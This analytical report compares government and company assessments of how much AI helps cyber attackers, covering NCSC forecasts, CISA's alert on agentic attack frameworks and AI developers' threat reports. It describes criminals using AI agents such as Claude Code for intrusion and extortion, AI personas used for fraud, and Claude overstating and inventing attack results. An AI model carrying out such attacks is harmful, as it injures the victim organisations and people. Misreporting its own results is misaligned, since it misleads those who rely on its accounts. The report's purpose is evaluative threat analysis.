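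RAND's trial is a better check on the grades for novices because it compared people with and without AI. It does little to confirm the grades, though, because the novices' gain could be due to chance. The gain came mostly at the start of an attack, which loosely fits the NCSC's view that AI would help novices get into a network but not move through it.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on the NCSC's 2025 forecast about automation. By June, AI agents were completing whole attack exercises on their own against undefended targets, and in December the FBI described real campaigns as "largely automated". The NCSC could reply that "largely" is not "fully", that its forecast concerned advanced attacks, and that people still chose the targets and goals of ARTEX. The forecast also left room for error, since "unlikely" means a probability of 25–35%. Even so, a security manager who read in 2025 that skilled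 attackers would have to stay involved may have planned for slower attacks than those the FBI described 19 months later.

The forecast about software flaws has been more accurate, at least in part. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. AI was therefore finding many more flaws, but the additional attacks that the NCSC expected by 2027 were not yet visible. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before criminals could use them, or the attacks may come later.

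Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. He said the rise would come because attackers could find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale, not because AI had "invented new ways to attack us". This is mainly a forecast of volume uplift, and it agrees with both earlier assessments, in which the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods. "Real prospect" is not a term on the British probability scale, so readers cannot tell how confident Horne was.

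The NCSC extended its projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, it judged that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but unlikely to change their basic goals.

Accounts differed on the probability of one of the new forecasts. Martin quoted the NCSC as calling a development in AI-powered malware "highly likely", which means 80–90%. The headline of Constantin (2026), *NCSC annual review*, described such malware as only "likely" to hit British infrastructure by 2028, which would mean 55–75% on the NCSC's scale. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), gave no probability and announced that the UK was "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

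In December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. In January 2024 it had expected only "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods up to 2025. The two statements are compatible because the 2024 one is about how attackers would use AI, while the 2026 one is about what AI models can do. A step change in the models makes a large increase in what criminals achieve more plausible, but it doesn't show how large the increase is.

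### Why the American reports contain less about criminals

The US and British judgements differed most in early 2024. The US agencies used information available up to 22 January, and the NCSC published its assessment on 24 January. The NCSC graded how much AI would help criminals and gave probabilities for its main judgements. The US agencies mentioned computer viruses once and gave no probability.

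Limited space explains at most part of the difference. The NCSC was writing only about AI and cyberattacks, whereas the U.S. Intelligence Community had to cover wars, missiles, drugs, terrorism and migration in 34 pages in 2026. A table of uplift by type of attacker would look out of place there. But the agencies could have included a sentence on AI and ransomware, since they included details such as the number of icebreakers Russia has (42) and the amount of fentanyl coming from Canada that border officers seized (77 pounds).

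ODNI's assessments also concentrate on the coming year, while both NCSC assessments looked about two years ahead, a longer view that suits a technology whose effects take time to spread. The shorter horizon explains less of the difference between the agencies' judgements than it seems to, because the NCSC said in 2024 that attackers of every kind were already using AI.

Secrecy may explain part of the difference. The US agencies offer policymakers more information "in a classified setting", so they may have graded AI's uplift to criminals in as much detail as the NCSC without saying so publicly. But the NCSC also uses classified intelligence, and it published its conclusions without revealing its sources. Secrecy also cannot explain why the 2026 report lacks the judgement that AI will "likely accelerate" cyber threats, because Gabbard stated it in public on the day the report came out.

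Each administration's priorities also affect the report. Gabbard told both committees that the 2026 edition followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, which begins with threats to the homeland. Foreign threats to US elections were missing for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026). Changes between editions therefore don't necessarily reflect changes in the evidence. But changing priorities don't explain why the report has no judgement on AI and criminals. It had none in 2024, under President Biden, or in 2025, when the agencies put criminals first.

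American analysts may also have rated AI as less important to criminals than British analysts did, though there is little sign of such a disagreement in 2026. Martin reports that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries, warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence within "months". However, that warning was about attackers in general and came more than two years after the 2024 assessments.

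The difference in readership probably explains more. The NCSC addresses its assessments to companies, public bodies, security professionals and sole traders. These readers have to decide whether to spend money on protection against phishing or on faster software updates, so they need to know which activities AI improves and for whom. Members of Congress mainly need to know how serious ransomware is, whatever tools the criminals use. The US agencies called ransomware groups a critical threat to American networks and infrastructure, which did not require estimating how much of the threat was due to AI.

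## CISA's statements and the companies' threat reports

CISA writes for much the same readers as the NCSC, but its 2023 plan for AI contains no estimate of how much AI helps attackers.

### A work plan for 2023 and 2024

CISA (2023) published its roadmap for AI in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. The roadmap includes tasks that the order gave the agency. Its five "lines of effort" are using AI in CISA's own work, helping others adopt AI systems securely, protecting critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI, cooperating with other agencies and countries, and hiring and training staff.

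Under the third line, CISA promised to meet AI developers regularly about security, share information on AI-driven threats with its partners, and assess and publish material about the risks to critical infrastructure. It also planned exercises in which participants would talk through an AI-enhanced attack. It would measure success by the "number of publications and engagements" that raised awareness of the risks. CISA could meet this goal without finding out whether AI had made attacks more likely to succeed. The agency acknowledged that effectiveness is hard to measure and said it was working on better measures.

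The roadmap takes it for granted that AI "expands the cyber threat landscape". It describes no attack and gives no probability.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and CISA has archived the roadmap. The roadmap covered only 2023 and 2024, so archiving it does not indicate that the agency changed its mind about the threat.

### From a warning to "numerous incidents"

In January 2024 Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* that generative AI would amplify existing risks to that year's elections but not create fundamentally new ones. In April CISA issued guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure, which treated attacks that use AI as one category of risk, alongside attacks on AI systems and failures in their design. Both described what could happen. CISA's most important statement on attackers, apart from the election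 warning it issued with the FBI in October 2026, came in an alert dated 30 November 2026.

CISA reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has "observed and responded to numerous incidents" in the United States involving programs that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. The programs it names are ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. The victims were federal civilian agencies; state, local, tribal and territorial governments; and critical infrastructure organisations.

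A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). CISA also did not distinguish criminals from state attackers, so its alert does not show how much of the activity was crime.

CISA said attackers use these programs to increase "the speed and scale of intrusions relative to traditional offensive cyber campaigns". It said they target more organisations and try a greater variety of ways in, but use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities as before. Unlike the FBI's fraud warnings, this compares attacks with and without AI, and it mostly describes an increase in the volume of attacks. Trying more ways into each target could also raise the success rate, though CISA gives no figures for either effect.

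The FBI had said two weeks earlier that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. CISA's alert refers readers to that warning but does not repeat the claim. The two agencies don't necessarily disagree, because a technique that defenders already know can still give a novice a new capability.

One case fits CISA's description less well. According to Greig, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had apparently used Cairn to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaching universities in Asia. If so, the program did more than speed up the use of known weaknesses. But most government accounts match CISA's. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German alerts also described familiar attacks that had become faster and more widespread.

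Companies that help hacking victims told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, Greig reported. These figures measure volume, but they cover attacks of every kind, and publicity about ARTEX may have led more victims to look for intruders or call for help.

### What companies reported up to 2025

CISA's alert also refers readers to blog posts by Google and Microsoft. Such companies can see things that the agencies can't. An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, and a security company can examine the victim's network after the attack.

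The companies' early reports were mostly about state-linked hackers, and the companies judged that AI gave them little extra help. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described five groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea that had used language models for research, translation, programming help and drafting phishing messages. OpenAI concluded that its models offered only limited, incremental help beyond what attackers could get from tools without AI. In January 2025 Google reported that attackers using its Gemini model had become more productive but had not yet developed novel capabilities. In October 2025 OpenAI still saw attackers using AI to speed up old methods.

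In November 2025 Google described the first malware it had found that uses a language model while running, for example to rewrite its own code and avoid detection. Google named two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, and called the development "still nascent". This design is evidence that AI helps attackers only if the malware also gets into more systems or stays hidden for longer.

### The extortion case of August 2025

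Anthropic went further in a threat report of 27 August 2025 (copy kept by Longterm Wiki). It described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The criminal used the agent to look for targets, collect passwords and get into networks. Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote alarming ransom notes to display on their machines. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000, instead of locking the files as ransomware gangs usually do. Anthropic judged that such an operation would otherwise have taken a team.

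Anthropic in effect claims that Claude let one person do the work of several, which would be a large increase in volume. It is less clear whether the criminal gained a new capability, because Anthropic could see the work Claude did but could not observe the same person attempting the attacks without it. The report does not establish how many victims paid.

This is very probably the case that Gabbard cited to the Senate. All four types of victim match, as does the use of stolen data for extortion. She dated the attacks to August 2025, the month Anthropic published its report. She spoke of "cyber actors" and Anthropic described one criminal, but this difference is small. If she took the example from the report, it is not independent confirmation by the intelligence agencies.

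China doesn't appear in the case. Defense One may have written of a "China-run" operation because China does appear in Anthropic's next major case. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into "a handful". Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, but found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. The attackers therefore had to check its work, which reduced the labour they saved.

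In the August report, Anthropic made a stronger claim about how much AI had helped in another case. A criminal was using Claude to make ransomware and selling it for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic judged that this person could not have written or repaired the essential parts without AI. That is plausible if the criminal kept asking for help with the basics. But people who can't write ransomware can often rent it, so the seller's customers may have gained little from Claude's help.

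### The 2026 reports

By 2026, the companies were describing criminals who had AI carry out attacks rather than advise on them, but the companies still disagreed about who benefited.

Microsoft was more cautious than Cisco Talos. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) identified a financially motivated group, Storm-3358, that had begun using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. On 25 November, in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), Microsoft listed six groups, including the Chinese state group Salt Typhoon, and judged that they used the program to "accelerate their existing workflows", which describes skilled attackers getting faster. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) instead warned that such programs lower "the skill threshold for attackers", as the FBI did on the same day.

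Google's language changed more than Microsoft's. In the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), its threat intelligence group described a move from "nascent" use of AI to "industrial-scale application". The next edition included a financially motivated attacker who used several AI agents to build and launch a mass theft of passwords in under six hours, CyberInsider reported. According to the title of the November edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), such activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold".

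It is getting harder to find attackers who don't use AI to compare with those who do. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that "all threat actors" can be assumed to use AI and that their operations have benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

Anthropic published the largest count. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. This fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast that AI would help little at that stage. But in the second half of that period, more of the attackers used Claude inside networks.

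Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, which they take as a sign that AI is giving attackers more help. But the score adds points for the attacker's intent and skill, what the model could contribute, and actual or potential damage, so it doesn't measure uplift. A skilled criminal who would have succeeded without AI can score highly. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, and they studied only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail.

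More surprisingly, they found that an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Novices were therefore not confined to low-risk activity. But Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would weaken the correlation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which is similar to researchers' definitions. The company looks for uplift in an attack's speed, scale and depth. Four of the report's cases involve criminals or an activist.

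| Attacker | What Anthropic recorded | Evidence of earlier ability |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software provider; in another theft, full control of a cloud system in about three hours | The collective was known for large data thefts |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacks on about 30 AI companies in about four days | Earlier break-ins at hotel booking and financial technology platforms |
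| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | None reported |
| Chinese dating-app studio | More than 4,700 AI personas that talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Already able to build and market apps |

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarised this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The cases in the table support only part of Anthropic's conclusion. The hacktivist is the most likely case of capability uplift, because one person found a new way into websites and built a search engine for stolen personal data. But Anthropic doesn't report what this person could do before using AI. The first two attackers come from groups or careers with a record of break-ins,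 so their cases are better evidence that AI increases the speed and volume of attacks.

The dating apps are the clearest example of AI increasing the volume of fraud. The studio advertised its service as fully human and charged users to keep talking, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. The personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If a person could write 1,000 messages a day, matching that output would have taken about 170 people. The studio still hired real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't make. Anthropic doesn't report how much money users lost or whether the AI personas persuaded them to spend more than human workers would have.

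### What a company can see

An AI company's threat report is good evidence that someone used AI at a particular step. The company has the attacker's instructions and the model's output, sometimes covering weeks of work, whereas a victim who complains to the FBI usually has only a message or a recording. The company may also see failed attacks that the FBI and CISA are unlikely to hear about.

But a developer sees only its own users. The FBI reports that Chinese models are the most common in the ARTEX installations that attackers control, and that DeepSeek's are the most popular because they are capable and cheap and have no observable safeguards against such use. A count of banned Claude accounts leaves out those attackers and may exaggerate the role of people careless enough to use a closely monitored service.

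The selection of cases is another limitation. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so readers can't use them to estimate how much AI helps the average criminal.

The companies also have products to sell. Four days after its overview of ARTEX, Microsoft published *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026), which promotes one of its own security products as the defence. Google placed an invitation to "Get a Demo" above its November findings. Anthropic advises readers to buy AI access only through authorised channels. This is sensible advice, because fraudulent resellers steal passwords, but it also helps Anthropic's sales. A developer also has an interest in reporting that criminals can do remarkable things with its model, because such a report advertises the model.

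Some security specialists have therefore been sceptical. After Anthropic's report on the Chinese group, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told *Ars Technica* that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Others complained that the report lacked technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let outsiders check it. In *AI in the Crosshairs*, Maier (2026) raises the limits of a "self-generated" report when discussing the one from September 2026.

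The companies can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. A developer has reasons to stay silent as well as to publish, because admitting that its product helped someone rob hospitals is embarrassing. Anthropic included technical traces in its September report, and Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks used by one of the Russian groups in that report. CISA's own incident work confirms that attackers use AI agents against real organisations. Tentler's objection is also weaker now that AI agents have completed entire attack exercises with instructions a novice could write. These answers make it more believable that the attacks happened as described, but there is still no comparison with the same attackers working without AI.

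### Counting exploited flaws

Figures from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, provide a partial check that doesn't depend on interpreting attackers' prompts. The number of recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026, while the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%. A steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws, so it doesn't prove that attackers gained nothing.

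That doubling doesn't measure uplift either. Defenders using AI found many of the new flaws, and attackers may have exploited more only because there were more to choose from. The figures also miss the kind of uplift that CISA describes. If criminals use AI to attack ten times as many organisations through the same flaw, VulnCheck still counts that flaw once.
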